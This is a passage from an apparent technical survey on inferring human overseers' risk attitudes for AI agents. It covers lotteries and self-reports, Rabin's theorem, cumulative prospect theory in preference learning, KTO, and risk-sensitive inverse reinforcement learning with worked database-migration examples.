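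In the largest comparison of methods, Frey and colleagues used 39 measures. According to the summary in *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19*, a general factor explained about half the variation and factors for specific areas explained the rest. What people said about themselves also differed substantially from what they did in behavioural tasks such as lotteries. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components*, a brain-imaging study that used the same kind of general factor, reports that the factor's retest reliability over six months was 0.85 (where 1 would mean identical rankings). This was higher than for any of the behavioural tasks. The comparison slightly favours self-reports, because a factor that combines many measures will usually be more stable than any one of them.

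One possible reason for the gap is that lottery tasks also test arithmetic. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* argues that self-reports are less likely to produce a false link between ability and risk attitude, because they draw on people's experience of real choices, while behavioural tasks put people in an unfamiliar situation. An overseer who struggles with the Holt-Laury list might switch late because she is confused rather than risk-averse.

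But real choices can also be misleading, because people differ in their opportunities to take risks. A person who has never owned stocks may be cautious, or she may have had no money to invest. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* distinguishes behavioural tasks from questions about attitudes and from records of how often people take risks, and notes that typically only the tasks give everyone the same opportunity to take a risk.

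### Why small gambles are a poor guide to large ones

An overseer may be willing to answer questions about a few dollars, while the decisions she oversees involve thousands. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that using expected utility theory to extrapolate from small stakes to large ones can lead to implausible conclusions. Suppose someone would turn down a coin flip to lose $100 or win $110 however rich or poor she was, which seems reasonable. If she maximises the expected utility of her wealth, and extra money never becomes more valuable to her as she gets richer, she must also turn down a coin flip to lose $1,000 or win any sum, however large.

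A rougher version of the proof needs only a little arithmetic. If she refuses the small bet, the next $110 would add no more to her utility than the last $100 did. Since each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before, a dollar is worth at most 10/11 as much to her when she is $110 above her current wealth as when she is $100 below it. Those two levels are $210 apart, and she would refuse the bet at any level of wealth, so the value of a dollar must fall by at least one eleventh every time she becomes $210 richer.

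Let a dollar at her current wealth be worth 1. The first $210 she could win is worth at most 210, the next $210 at most 210 × 10/11, and so on. Even an infinite prize is therefore worth at most

210 × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …) = 210 × 11 = 2,310

The first $210 she loses lowers her utility by at least 210, the next $210 by at least 210 × 11/10, and so on. After eight steps, or $1,680, the total is about 2,402, which is more than 2,310, the upper limit on the utility she could get from any gain. She would therefore refuse to risk $1,680 on a coin flip, however much she could win. Rabin's more careful proof lowers the figure to $1,000.

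Holt and Laury found the same problem in their data. A utility function with constant absolute risk aversion, under which wealth doesn't affect which bets a person accepts, fitted the choices on their original list, predicting five safe choices. With payoffs 20 times larger, the same function predicted nine safe choices, but people made only six on average. An AI agent that used such a function to extrapolate from an overseer's small gambles would refuse large risks that she would take.

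Constant relative risk aversion, if applied only to the payoffs, errs in the other direction by implying that people make the same number of safe choices at every scale, whereas the average rose from 5.2 to 7.2. Holt and Laury fitted the data better with a function that combines constant relative and constant absolute risk aversion. Their estimates imply that the coefficient of relative risk aversion rises from about 0.3 at $2 to about 1.2 at $180. But because the function was fitted to sums of up to a few hundred dollars, it is still weak evidence about how people treat risks involving thousands.

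The main reply to Rabin comes from the economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) summarises their argument that Rabin's theorem is a problem if people maximise the expected utility of their total wealth, but not if they maximise the expected utility of income, meaning what they gain or lose in a given decision. If someone judges each bet separately, her dislike of losing $100 doesn't imply anything about how she would value a dollar if she were much richer.

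Holt and Laury's results give this reply some support. Among 46 people who had won $77 on the high-stakes list, 21 made as many safe choices on the next low-stakes list as on the first, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. Their winnings do not seem to have changed their risk attitude.

Critics answer that the reply abandons what most economists mean by expected utility. Judging outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point is a central idea of cumulative prospect theory, a rival model in which losses count more than gains and people distort probabilities. Rabin himself suspected that people refuse small bets because they are averse to losses. However, Safra and Segal (2008) show in *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* that similar arguments apply to general alternatives to expected utility, so giving up the theory is not enough to escape the difficulty.

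The reply seems right about how people answer these questions, but it means developers have to know what starting point an overseer used. Dohmen and colleagues included people's wealth when they analysed answers to a hypothetical investment question, and obtained risk-aversion coefficients mainly between 1 and 10. Holt and Laury counted only the payoffs and found values centred between about 0.3 and 0.5. A developer who confused the two kinds of coefficient could make an agent far too cautious or far too bold.

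An agent that makes many decisions can also forgo large gains by judging each one separately. If it refused 10,000 independent coin flips to lose $100 or win $110, it would give up $50,000 on average to avoid roughly a one-in-a-million chance of losing money overall. An overseer who turned down one such bet might well want the agent to accept all 10,000.

### Should developers use lotteries at all?

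Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on hypothetical lotteries to align AI agents with their users. They prefer data on what people actually do, along with self-reports. They argue that hypothetical choices differ from real ones and that results vary between methods and contexts. Lotteries also demand a lot of effort from users. Laboratories usually pay out one of the choices, but an AI assistant learning about its user presumably would not.

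Their proposal starts with the 0-to-10 question and sorts users into five broad classes, each with its own version of the agent. For an international flight, the agent would send users who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, those who answered between 4 and 6 three hours early, and those who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. It would then adjust to how each user behaves with flights, without applying what it learned there to other areas, such as investments.

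There is a strong case against using hypothetical lotteries to measure one user's risk attitude precisely and apply it everywhere. The case for self-reports is weaker than it looks, because the main evidence that the 0-to-10 question measures risk attitudes is that it predicts choices in a paid lottery, and it predicts them poorly. If lotteries are a good measure, the self-report is a rough substitute for them; if they are a bad one, it loses some of its support, although it still predicts smoking and self-employment. The title of a newer study, *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, reports a less favourable result for predicting behaviour outside lotteries too. The study deliberately asked about people's attraction to risk separately from how often they took risks.

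An agent also can't decide what to do from a score of 3 out of 10 alone. In the airport example, the number of hours comes from the developer, not from the user's answer. To calculate whether avoiding a 5% risk of losing data is worth a two-hour delay, the agent needs a utility function or something similar. Dohmen and colleagues did convert the scale into coefficients of relative risk aversion, but they needed answers to a hypothetical lottery to do so. For someone with no wealth, a score of 0 corresponds to a coefficient of about 2.9, and each further point lowers it by 0.381.

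Behaviour is harder to interpret than Clatterbuck and colleagues' recommendation might suggest. A traveller who arrives at the airport six hours early may be very risk-averse, may stand to lose a job if she misses her flight, or may just like airports. The same competing explanations made Anna, Beth and Carol indistinguishable when they all asked for a backup, and we couldn't tell which is right from a longer record of early arrivals. Lotteries with stated odds and payoffs at least hold the stakes and probabilities constant.

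The objection about payment also matters less for overseers than for ordinary users. A company may have millions of users but only a few dozen overseers, so it could afford to pay the overseers for some of their choices. Dohmen and colleagues kept their costs down by giving each participant a one-in-seven chance of payment. Payment would give overseers a reason to think about gambles over money or their own working hours, though a database loss would still be imaginary.

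Clatterbuck and colleagues do not rule out lotteries entirely, but they advise developers who use them to ask coarse questions about the agent's area of work and to make the choices resemble real ones. One of their examples is a choice between two flights. The first has a 40% chance of taking 14 hours and a 60% chance of taking 16, and the second has a 40% chance of taking 8 hours and a 60% chance of taking 20. Both take 15.2 hours on average, so a preference for the first suggests risk aversion about travel time, and developers do not need to infer it from choices about money.

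The database overseer could face a similar choice between a sure delay and a 5% chance of 100 hours' rebuilding work, but she should also be told who would do the rebuilding. The lotteries and survey questions discussed here mostly concern risks people take for themselves, and an overseer who would risk her own weekend may be much more careful with someone else's.

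## Separating risk attitude from reward in comparisons of uncertain outcomes

Lotteries measure an overseer's risk attitude in a separate test. A developer might prefer to learn it from the comparisons that train the reward model, but most of those contain no uncertainty for the overseer to react to.

### What recordings leave out

Recordings of finished migrations have the same weakness as decisions made without uncertainty. A recording shows what happened but not what else could have happened, so Anna, Beth and Carol would all rank a prompt migration above one delayed by a backup, and both above one that lost the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) points out that no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce the same preferences over an agent's recorded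 behaviour.

An overseer who minds every hour of delay equally and one who minds long delays disproportionately would both rank recorded delays from shortest to longest, although they would accept very different guaranteed delays to avoid a gamble. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they would make mistakes at different rates, which gives some information about the intervals between their scores. But how reliably an overseer tells two delays apart need not reflect how willing she is to gamble on them.

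In *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023) tested Christiano and colleagues' method in simple grid worlds. They warn that the preference data may contain no information about risk because of how the queries are built. They add that the training algorithm doesn't explicitly account for risk either.

Recordings can also make a lucky gamble look like a good decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes a simulated delivery task in which some squares gave a higher or a lower reward with equal probability. The researchers generated 3,000 comparisons per task in two ways, with simulated overseers judging clips either by the total reward collected or by regret, meaning how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Learning from regret always led to near-optimal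 behaviour, unlike learning from total reward.

To learn about an overseer's risk attitude, the developer has to show her what might happen under each option and how likely each outcome is. For example, she might choose between a migration that is certain to finish two hours late and one that has a 95% chance of finishing on time and a 5% chance of losing the data. Her choice depends on her values, her stakes and her risk attitude, so the model of her choice has to represent each one.

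### The formulas of prospect theory

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) proposed cumulative prospect theory as a description of how people actually choose. The theory changes both the rewards and the probabilities in the expected-utility sum.

It measures each outcome as a gain or loss x from a reference point, such as what the person expected. A value function then converts x:

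v(x) = x^α if x ≥ 0, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^η if x < 0

The exponents α and η set the curvature. If they are below 1, each further dollar gained or lost counts for less than the one before. The coefficient λ measures loss aversion, and losses count for more than gains when it is above 1. Tversky and Kahneman fitted these parameters to the choices of 25 graduate students. The median exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, and the median λ was 2.25. With these medians, winning $100 is worth about 58 and losing $100 is worth about −129.

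A weighting function converts the probabilities. A common choice is the one that Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived from a set of axioms:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

At γ = 1, the weighting function leaves probabilities unchanged. When γ is below 1, it raises probabilities under 1/e (about 37%) and lowers those above. With γ = 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 8%, a 5% chance 14%, a 50% chance 45% and a 95% chance 85%.

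Applying w to each outcome separately would produce implausible rankings. With γ = 0.61, a 10% chance of 100 hours' rebuilding work would have a weight of 19%, while a 5% chance of 100 hours and a 5% chance of 99 would have a combined weight of 28%. The overseer would then consider the second prospect worse, although it never involves more work than the first.

The cumulative version avoids this by weighting ranges of outcomes. For losses, we list the outcomes from worst to mildest, and the decision weight of the i-th is

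π_i = w(p₁ + … + p_i) − w(p₁ + … + p_(i−1))

The decision weight of a loss is the weight of getting that outcome or something worse, minus the weight of getting something worse. Suppose a migration has a 5% chance of losing all the data and a 10% chance of losing some of it. The total loss has a decision weight of w(5%), or 14%. The partial loss has a decision weight of w(15%) − w(5%), or about 9%, which is slightly less than its probability. For gains, the calculation starts from the best outcome and works downwards, and γ may have a different value.

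Adding up the outcomes gives the value of an option, which takes the place of the score in the Bradley-Terry model:

V(A) = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + … and P(A over B) = σ(β(V(A) − V(B)))

Each x is now the reward of an outcome minus the reward at the reference point. The rationality parameter β measures how reliably the overseer's choices follow these values. At β = 0 she picks at random. The training algorithm can fit the rewards, the risk parameters and β together, using the same loss as before.

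### Twenty delays or seven

If the overseer who demanded backups from a 5% risk upwards weights outcomes by their probabilities, her threshold implies that she considers the loss 20 times as bad as the delay. If she instead uses Prelec's formula with γ = 0.61, she gives a 5% risk a weight of 0.142, and the same threshold implies that the loss is only 1/0.142, or about 7, times as bad.

The table repeats the calculation for other risk thresholds. Each figure is the loss, measured in delays, that we would infer for an overseer who starts asking for backups at that threshold.

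| Risk at which she starts asking | Probabilities at face value | Weighted with γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 12.7 |
| 5% | 20 | 7.0 |
| 20% | 5 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 2.2 |

A learner that assumes expected utility estimates losses nearly correctly from choices involving even chances, but overestimates the loss from rare disasters eightfold. Correcting this error also changes how an agent should act on the inferred loss. If losing the data is as bad as 7 delays and the agent weights outcomes by their stated probabilities, it will make backups only when the risk is above about 14%. The inferred loss doesn't settle whether the agent should use that threshold or copy her 5% threshold.

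The figure of 7 is less certain than it looks, because Tversky and Kahneman estimated 0.61 for gains and used a different weighting formula. Losing data is a loss, and their median estimate for losses was 0.69. With their formula and that value, a 5% chance has a weight of 11%, and the data is worth about 9 delays. A developer who uses typical parameters instead of measuring the overseer's own also assumes that she is typical.

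### A simulated test

In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a learner can recover rewards and risk parameters together. They simulated a robot moving among pedestrians in corridors, doorways, intersections and open spaces. In each scene the robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. The pedestrians' movements varied, so the researchers simulated each action 50 times to estimate its distribution of outcomes.

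They described each outcome by five features and gave each a weight in the true reward: 0.10 for the distance kept from pedestrians, −0.20 for making them change course, 0.30 for progress towards the goal, 0.05 for a smooth path, and −0.25 for collisions. Three kinds of synthetic overseer then compared pairs of actions:

- The first maximised expected utility.
- The second followed prospect theory with Tversky and Kahneman's medians (exponents of 0.88, λ of 2.25, and 0.61 and 0.69 for the weighting).
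- The third, called "Strong", had exaggerated risk parameters (exponents of 0.80, λ of 3 and 0.50 for the weighting).

If a collision is the worst outcome, counts as a loss and happens in one simulation in 50, the second overseer gives it a weight of about 8% and the third about 14%.

Tung and colleagues trained two learners on these comparisons. One assumed expected utility and estimated only the five feature weights, while the other estimated the weights and the parameters of prospect theory together. They judged both learners in new scenes by action regret, the value lost when the learner's chosen action differs from the overseer's.

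Each learner did better than the other with the overseers it was designed for. With the expected-utility overseer, the expected-utility learner had lower regret because the prospect-theory learner had to estimate extra parameters that didn't help. With both prospect-theory overseers, the prospect-theory learner had substantially lower regret. Its regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the expected-utility learner's remained higher.

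Tung and colleagues call these results preliminary and tested no human subjects. Their prospect-theory learner used the same formulas as the overseers it was learning from, an advantage it would not have with people. The synthetic overseers also used all 50 simulations of an action, with their exact frequencies. A developer would have to find a way to show people this much information, and the display could affect people's choices.

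The researchers suggest that the prospect-theory learner can separate reward weights from risk attitude. Regret is only indirect evidence for this, because a learner that assumes expected utility could have the right feature weights and still choose differently from an overseer who overweights collisions. The paper doesn't report how close the recovered weights or risk parameters were to the true ones.

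### Earlier evidence from people

Modelling people's risk attitudes in robotics is an older idea, and Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) did test it on people in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*. They wanted to predict what a human partner would do, so they compared prospect theory with the "noisy rational" model, in which people usually choose the option with the highest expected reward but sometimes make mistakes.

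In the first study, 30 online participants imagined driving a rental car towards a yellow light. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket. Stopping would make them late and cost less, on average, than a 95% risk of the ticket but more than a 5% risk. The researchers varied the time limit and how much participants knew about the odds. Most people stopped in every condition, including those with only a 5% chance of a red light, where accelerating was the better choice on average. Both models predicted behaviour about equally well when the risk was 95%, but prospect theory was clearly more accurate when it was 5%. When one option was much better than the other, people chose it 93% of the time, so the errors seem to matter mainly when expected rewards are close.

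The second study involved stacking cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points for certain, while an unstable one earned 105 points if it stood but collapsed 80% of the time. Most of the 50 people surveyed online preferred the stable tower. Ten others then built towers with the robot in a laboratory and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used the prospect-theory model, it got in their way less and they finished faster.

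This is good evidence that people don't simply maximise expected points, but weaker evidence of why. The unstable tower was worth 21 points on average, only one more than the stable one. Someone who maximises expected utility would prefer the stable tower if her utility curved only slightly, such as points raised to the power of 0.97. Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters predict the opposite choice, because they weight the 20% chance of success as if it were 26%, which values the unstable tower at about 15.7 and the stable one at about 14.0. Kwon and colleagues could match the choices because they fitted the parameters to their participants, and they acknowledge that a robot with little data could overfit.

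Their robot also had to be given the rewards and probabilities in advance, so it learned how people treat risk but not what they value. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) aimed to recover rewards and risk parameters together from demonstrations.

### Telling curvature, loss aversion and weighting apart

Prospect theory explains cautious behaviour by the curvature of the value function, loss aversion and probability weighting. Whether a developer can distinguish them depends on which questions overseers are asked.

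The original database choice cannot measure loss aversion, because both the delay and the lost data are losses compared with a prompt and complete migration. λ therefore multiplies the value of both options, and doubling it has the same effect on her choices as doubling β. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) states that, in general, λ measures loss aversion only in mixed gambles, which combine a possible gain with a possible loss.

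Tversky and Kahneman's experiment shows the difference between loss aversion and curvature. Their subjects compared two even gambles, one offering a gain of $50 or a loss of $20, and the other a loss of $50 or a gain that the researchers varied. The median subject required that gain to be $112, which is $62 more than the gain in the first gamble, to make up for risking another $30. The researchers then added $70 to the amounts in the first gamble and to the $50 loss, so that nobody could lose money. The median subject then required only $29 more to make up for the same $30. Since the gaps between the amounts were almost the same, curvature can hardly explain such a large change. *Probabilistic Risk Sensitivity and Loss Aversion in Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2026) draws the same distinction in theory. Loss aversion concerns how losses weigh against gains, while curvature, or diminishing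 sensitivity, applies within gains and within losses.

Curvature and probability weighting are harder to separate. The median subject considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as losing $8 for certain. Someone who minds every dollar equally would give this answer if she weighted the 5% as 8%, but so would someone whose value function has an exponent of 0.88 if she weighted it as 11%. Changing the $100 to $1,000 doesn't help, because both would then name $80.

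They begin to differ when neither outcome is zero. For a 5% chance of losing $150 and a 95% chance of losing $50, the first person's certainty equivalent is a loss of $58 and the second's is a loss of $60. The median subject answered $60, but a developer would need very consistent answers to rely on a $2 difference.

The next table lists the variation that each quantity requires, with an example for the database overseer.

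| Quantity | Variation needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature | Outcomes of many sizes, with neither outcome at zero | An even chance of 10 or 50 hours' delay against a sure delay |
| Loss aversion | Gains set against losses | An even chance of finishing two hours early or one hour late |
| Probability weighting | The same outcomes at many probabilities | A 1%, 5%, 50% or 95% chance of 100 hours' rebuilding |

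Some questions test probability weighting without any assumption about utility. In an example from Tversky and Kahneman, most people prefer a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. If both options include a further 32% chance of $20,000, most people switch to the one with a chance of $30,000. Under expected utility, the shared 32% adds the same amount to both options, so it can't change the choice, whatever the prizes are worth to the person choosing. *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function* uses "ladders" of such questions, which differ only in the size of the shared part. The results supported a weighting curve whose curvature reverses at about 40%.

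Even varied questions may not reveal whether a person's choices reflect curved utility or weighted probabilities. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated answers to 50 lotteries from people who had only one of the two, and tested how often standard statistical methods identified which one. The methods were right at least 99% of the time when weighting produced the answers. When curved utility produced them, two criteria that penalise a model for its number of parameters were right 48% of the time, no better than guessing, while testing on held-out answers was right 68% of the time.

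Both models had two parameters, but the weighting model could fit more patterns, including noise. A criterion that penalised this flexibility directly was right 99% of the time in both cases. A better fit from a prospect-theory reward model is therefore weak evidence that an overseer distorts probabilities. Cueva also found that curvature has little effect on the predicted answers when payoffs vary little, and the same is true of weighting when probabilities vary little.

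Whether risk attitude can be separated from reward also depends on the form of the reward model. Tung and colleagues' reward was a weighted sum of measured features, which allows a separate value function. A neural network that can give every outcome any score could absorb the value function's curvature and loss aversion into those scores, if the reference point stays fixed. Only the probability weighting would remain separate, because the same outcome can appear with different probabilities.

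Tversky and Kahneman were wary of estimating so many parameters for each person. Their subjects spent three hours answering questions, yet when six of the questions were repeated in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. An overseer who labels chatbot answers would have to spend a lot of time on such questions to give more consistent answers.

### Why KTO does not measure anyone's risk attitude

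Prospect theory is best known in language-model training from Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation, which has a different purpose. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which trains a model on single answers that people have marked as desirable or undesirable. It does not need pairs of answers or gambles.

For each answer, let r be the logarithm of how many times more probable the answer is under the model in training than under the model it started from. The reference point z₀ is roughly the average of r over the model's own answers. Training then maximises the average of

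λ_D σ(b(r − z₀)) for desirable answers and λ_U σ(b(z₀ − r)) for undesirable ones

The S-shaped function σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, which is numerically unstable in training. Like theirs, it flattens for large gains and losses. A higher b makes it flatten sooner, which Ethayarajh and colleagues interpret as more risk aversion for gains and more risk seeking for losses. They leave out probability weighting because people do not see the full range of answers a model might give.

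The developer chooses b, λ_D and λ_U rather than estimating them from an overseer's choices. By default λ_D and λ_U are both 1, so there is no loss aversion. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples in one experiment, they raised λ_D to 13.33 to compensate for the resulting imbalance in the dataset, so that value does not measure how much more an overseer cares about gains than losses.

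The curved shape seems to help training. One 7-billion-parameter model solved 53.5% of the problems in a school mathematics test when trained with KTO, compared with 40.0% when trained with DPO. Replacing the curve with a straight line, which would represent risk neutrality, cut the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 6.1%. These results show which loss function trains a good model, but they don't measure an overseer's own attitude to risk. *MR-Align* (2025) has since used KTO's loss to make reasoning models more factual, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adapts the approach to continuous control.

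Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that ordinary comparisons could not supply the missing information. Suppose two answers to a prompt have rewards of 1 and −1, and the reference point is 0. Adding 2 to both rewards leaves the Bradley-Terry probability of picking each answer unchanged, but it turns the second answer from a loss into a gain, which changes its value under prospect theory. They expect the value function for text to differ from the one for money, and leave how it varies between people to future work.

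## Inferring risk attitude from observed behaviour and chosen questions

Logging what an overseer does at work doesn't interrupt her the way lotteries and comparisons of risky options do. Inverse reinforcement learning uses such a log to look for the reward or cost function that would make her behaviour optimal. It usually assumes that she cares only about the average result, so risk-sensitive versions also infer how she treats uncertainty.

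### Judging a gamble by its worst cases

*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) represents a person's risk attitude as a risk measure, a rule that turns an uncertain cost into a single number. Examples include the average cost and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level α, which is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases.

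Suppose migrating a database at once carries a 5% chance of 100 hours of rebuilding. Half of the worst 10% of cases are then total losses and half go well, so the CVaR at 10% is 50 hours. An overseer who judges gambles by this measure would accept a sure delay of up to 50 hours to avoid the risk. The table gives the CVaR at other levels, and for a second migration that also has a 10% chance of a 20-hour partial loss.

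| Share of worst cases that count | 5% chance of 100 hours | 5% chance of 100 hours and 10% chance of 20 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the plain average) | 5 hours | 7 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 14 hours |
| 20% | 25 hours | 35 hours |
| 10% | 50 hours | 60 hours |
| 5% | 100 hours | 100 hours |

CVaR is a coherent risk measure, which means that it satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: if one option never costs more than another, whatever happens, its risk is no higher.
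- Translation invariance: adding a sure hour to an option adds exactly one hour to its risk.
- Positive homogeneity: doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- Subadditivity: the risk of two costs taken together is no higher than the sum of their separate risks, so diversifying never hurts.

People don't always follow these axioms, even though the axioms seem reasonable for a bank or a robot. Positive homogeneity implies that an overseer is equally cautious whatever the size of the stakes, but Holt and Laury's subjects became more cautious as real payoffs grew.

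### The risk envelope

When there are finitely many outcomes, every coherent risk measure is the highest average cost over some set of probability distributions, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. A person with such a risk measure acts as if any distribution in the envelope might be true, and judges each plan by the one that is worst for that plan. If the envelope contains only the actual probabilities, she is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, she considers only each plan's worst outcome.

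For CVaR at 10%, the envelope contains every distribution in which no outcome has more than ten times its stated probability. In the second migration, the worst such distribution gives total loss and partial loss a 50% chance each, for an average of 60 hours, as in the table.

An envelope can also represent doubt about the probabilities. In the Ellsberg paradox, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture, and drawing a red ball pays $10. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn. They still prefer it if black pays instead, so no single estimate of the second urn's contents explains both choices. *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains both with an envelope that contains every mixture. The second urn's worst average payoff is then zero for either colour, compared with $5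 for the first.

The envelope covers both an overseer who trusts the agent's 5% estimate but is cautious and one who suspects that the risk might be 50%, so it can't distinguish between them. Better evidence about the risk should reassure only the second overseer.

### What one action rules out

Singh and colleagues start with an envelope that contains every distribution and use each observed action to remove some of them. A case with two outcomes shows how this works. Suppose an overseer can spend u hours, up to 10, on precautions before a migration. If the migration then fails, staff need (10 − u)² hours to rebuild the data. When the chance of failure is q, the average cost in hours is

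u + q(10 − u)²

The average cost is lowest when q = 1 / (2(10 − u)). The overseer spends 5 hours on precautions, which is the best choice if q is 10% and gives an average cost of 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7.5 hours. If her envelope included any higher chance of failure, the worst-case average would be above 7.5 hours, and she could have lowered it by spending more time. The method therefore removes every chance above 10% from the envelope. If the actual chance is 5%, a risk-neutral overseer would have taken no precautions.

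Her action doesn't reveal the lower end of the envelope. She would spend 5 hours whether the envelope ran from 2% to 10% or from 8% to 10%, because this decision depends only on the highest chance she guards against.

With more outcomes, the method finds all distributions under which no small change to the action would lower its average cost. It takes the highest average cost the action has under any of these distributions, then removes every distribution that gives the action a higher average cost. With three outcomes, we can draw all possible distributions as a triangle, and each action cuts off a piece along a straight line. If the person chose optimally, the remaining region always contains the true envelope.

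In a simulation with three outcomes, the remaining area closely matched the true envelope after about 20 observations. Singh and colleagues prove that, with unlimited observations covering all situations, the result predicts every action correctly. The proof assumes the observer knows the costs and that they are strictly convex, which roughly means that each further step away from the best action raises the cost by more than the last.

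If the costs are also unknown, the method can directly infer only the products of each probability and each cost weight. The probabilities add up to 1, and the researchers scale the weights to do the same, so summing all the products that share a probability gives that probability, and summing all those that share a weight gives that weight. This worked well in a simulation with 200 observations, but it is not guaranteed to work in every case. For example, if a driver can hit the car in front only when it brakes, a strong dislike of collisions and an expectation of braking will lead to similar behaviour.

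### Ten drivers behind an erratic car

Singh and colleagues tested risk-sensitive inference on ten people in a driving simulator. Each participant had to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car had a 30% chance each of carrying on as before, accelerating or braking, and a 10% chance of changing lanes. Participants knew about the four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, they drove for one minute to provide training data and another to provide test data.

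Drivers plan several manoeuvres ahead, which made it intractable to remove distributions one action at a time. The researchers instead described the envelope by a lower and an upper limit on the probability of each manoeuvre, then chose the limits and cost weights that made the observed driving most probable. The resulting envelope is not guaranteed to contain the true one.

The risk-neutral comparison model estimated the cost weights but used the true probabilities. On the test data, the risk-sensitive model's errors in predicting the distance between the cars were about 11% smaller on average, ranging from 2.6% to 22.0% smaller across participants. For relative speed, its errors ranged from 0.3% larger to 23.1% smaller.

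The largest improvement was for a participant who stayed about six car lengths behind. The inferred envelope put the probability of braking at roughly 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%. The two models had similar cost weights for this person, so most of the gain seems to come from the envelope. The risk-sensitive model sometimes predicted braking too early when the cars were far apart, which Singh and colleagues attribute to slight overfitting. For another participant, who drove about three car lengths behind, the two models predicted the distance about equally well, as expected for someone close to risk-neutral.

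These are predictions of real people's behaviour on new data, so they are good evidence that the risk-neutral model leaves something out. They are weaker evidence about risk attitude, because participants had to guess the probabilities from a few minutes of driving, and a risk-neutral driver who thought the leader braked 60% of the time would also keep her distance. A fairer comparison would let the risk-neutral model estimate the driver's beliefs too.

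### Fitting a value function instead

Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, start from the rival model, prospect theory. They assume that the person learns by trial and error and has a value function with one exponent and one multiplier for gains and another pair for losses. Their algorithm calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the fit to her observed behaviour, adjusts the parameters to improve the fit, and repeats.

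In their model, the value a person places on an uncertain prospect is also the reference point from which she measures gains and losses. In a simple version, this value is the number z at which her weighted gains above z equal her weighted losses below it. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of saving 100 hours or none, and she weights gains by 0.5 and losses by 1.5. Then 0.5 × (100 − z) = 1.5 × z, so z is 25 hours, half the gamble's average. If we saw her choose any sure saving above 25 hours over the gamble, but none below it, we could infer that she weights losses three times as heavily as gains, but not the weights themselves.

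A model with a few parameters is easier to interpret than a many-sided envelope, and it can represent a person who is cautious about gains but takes risks to avoid losses. However, Singh and colleagues object that this approach fixes the form of the value function and the risk measure in advance, and that each adjustment requires recomputing the person's best behaviour, which is slow in large problems.

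Ratliff and Mazumdar demonstrated the method on a grid world and on a model of ride-sharing passengers who respond to price changes. They used a ride-sharing company's data on prices and travel times to set the rewards and transition probabilities in the second model. This makes the passengers' situation realistic, but it doesn't show what real passengers chose.

### Why one environment is not enough

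In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) return to expected utility. They assume the observer knows the reward and wants to learn the person's utility function for the total reward she accumulates.

The total matters because people may take different risks depending on what they already have. In Lazzati and Metelli's example, someone chooses between a certain €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people to gamble if they have already earned at least €1,000, but to take the €50 if they have earned nothing. A coherent risk measure applied to the total can't represent this, because under translation invariance the €1,000 shifts the value of both options equally and leaves their ranking unchanged.

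Lazzati and Metelli asked 15 members of their lab what they would do at each point of a five-step problem with monetary rewards, depending on how much they had earned so far. Ten of them changed at least some of their choices according to their earnings. Inverse reinforcement learning models that let a choice depend only on the current situation cannot represent this behaviour. But the group was small, and the result does not show that expected utility is the right explanation.

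Even perfect knowledge of a person's behaviour in one environment usually does not determine her utility function. Suppose she prefers a sure reward of 1 to an even chance of 0 or 2. We learn that a reward of 1 is at least halfway up her utility scale from 0 to 2, but nothing precise about rewards of 0.5 or 1.5. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can fit everything a person does in one environment but prescribe completely different behaviour once the probabilities or rewards change.

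Observing an overseer in several environments narrows the range of utility functions she could have, since her function must fit her behaviour in all of them. Knowing all of her optimal policies in every possible environment of a given size provably identifies the function uniquely, if there are at least three states, two actions and two steps. No developer could collect that much data, so the theorem shows what is possible in principle rather than how many environments are enough. As in inverse decision theory, environments without randomness don't help.

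One of Lazzati and Metelli's algorithms starts with a guess at the utility function and computes how someone with that function would behave. It then lowers the utility of totals she would reach more often than the observed person does, and raises the utility of totals she would reach less often. With data from only one environment, such as the lab members' answers, many utility functions fit, and the algorithm can find only one of them. They tested it with several environments only in simulation.

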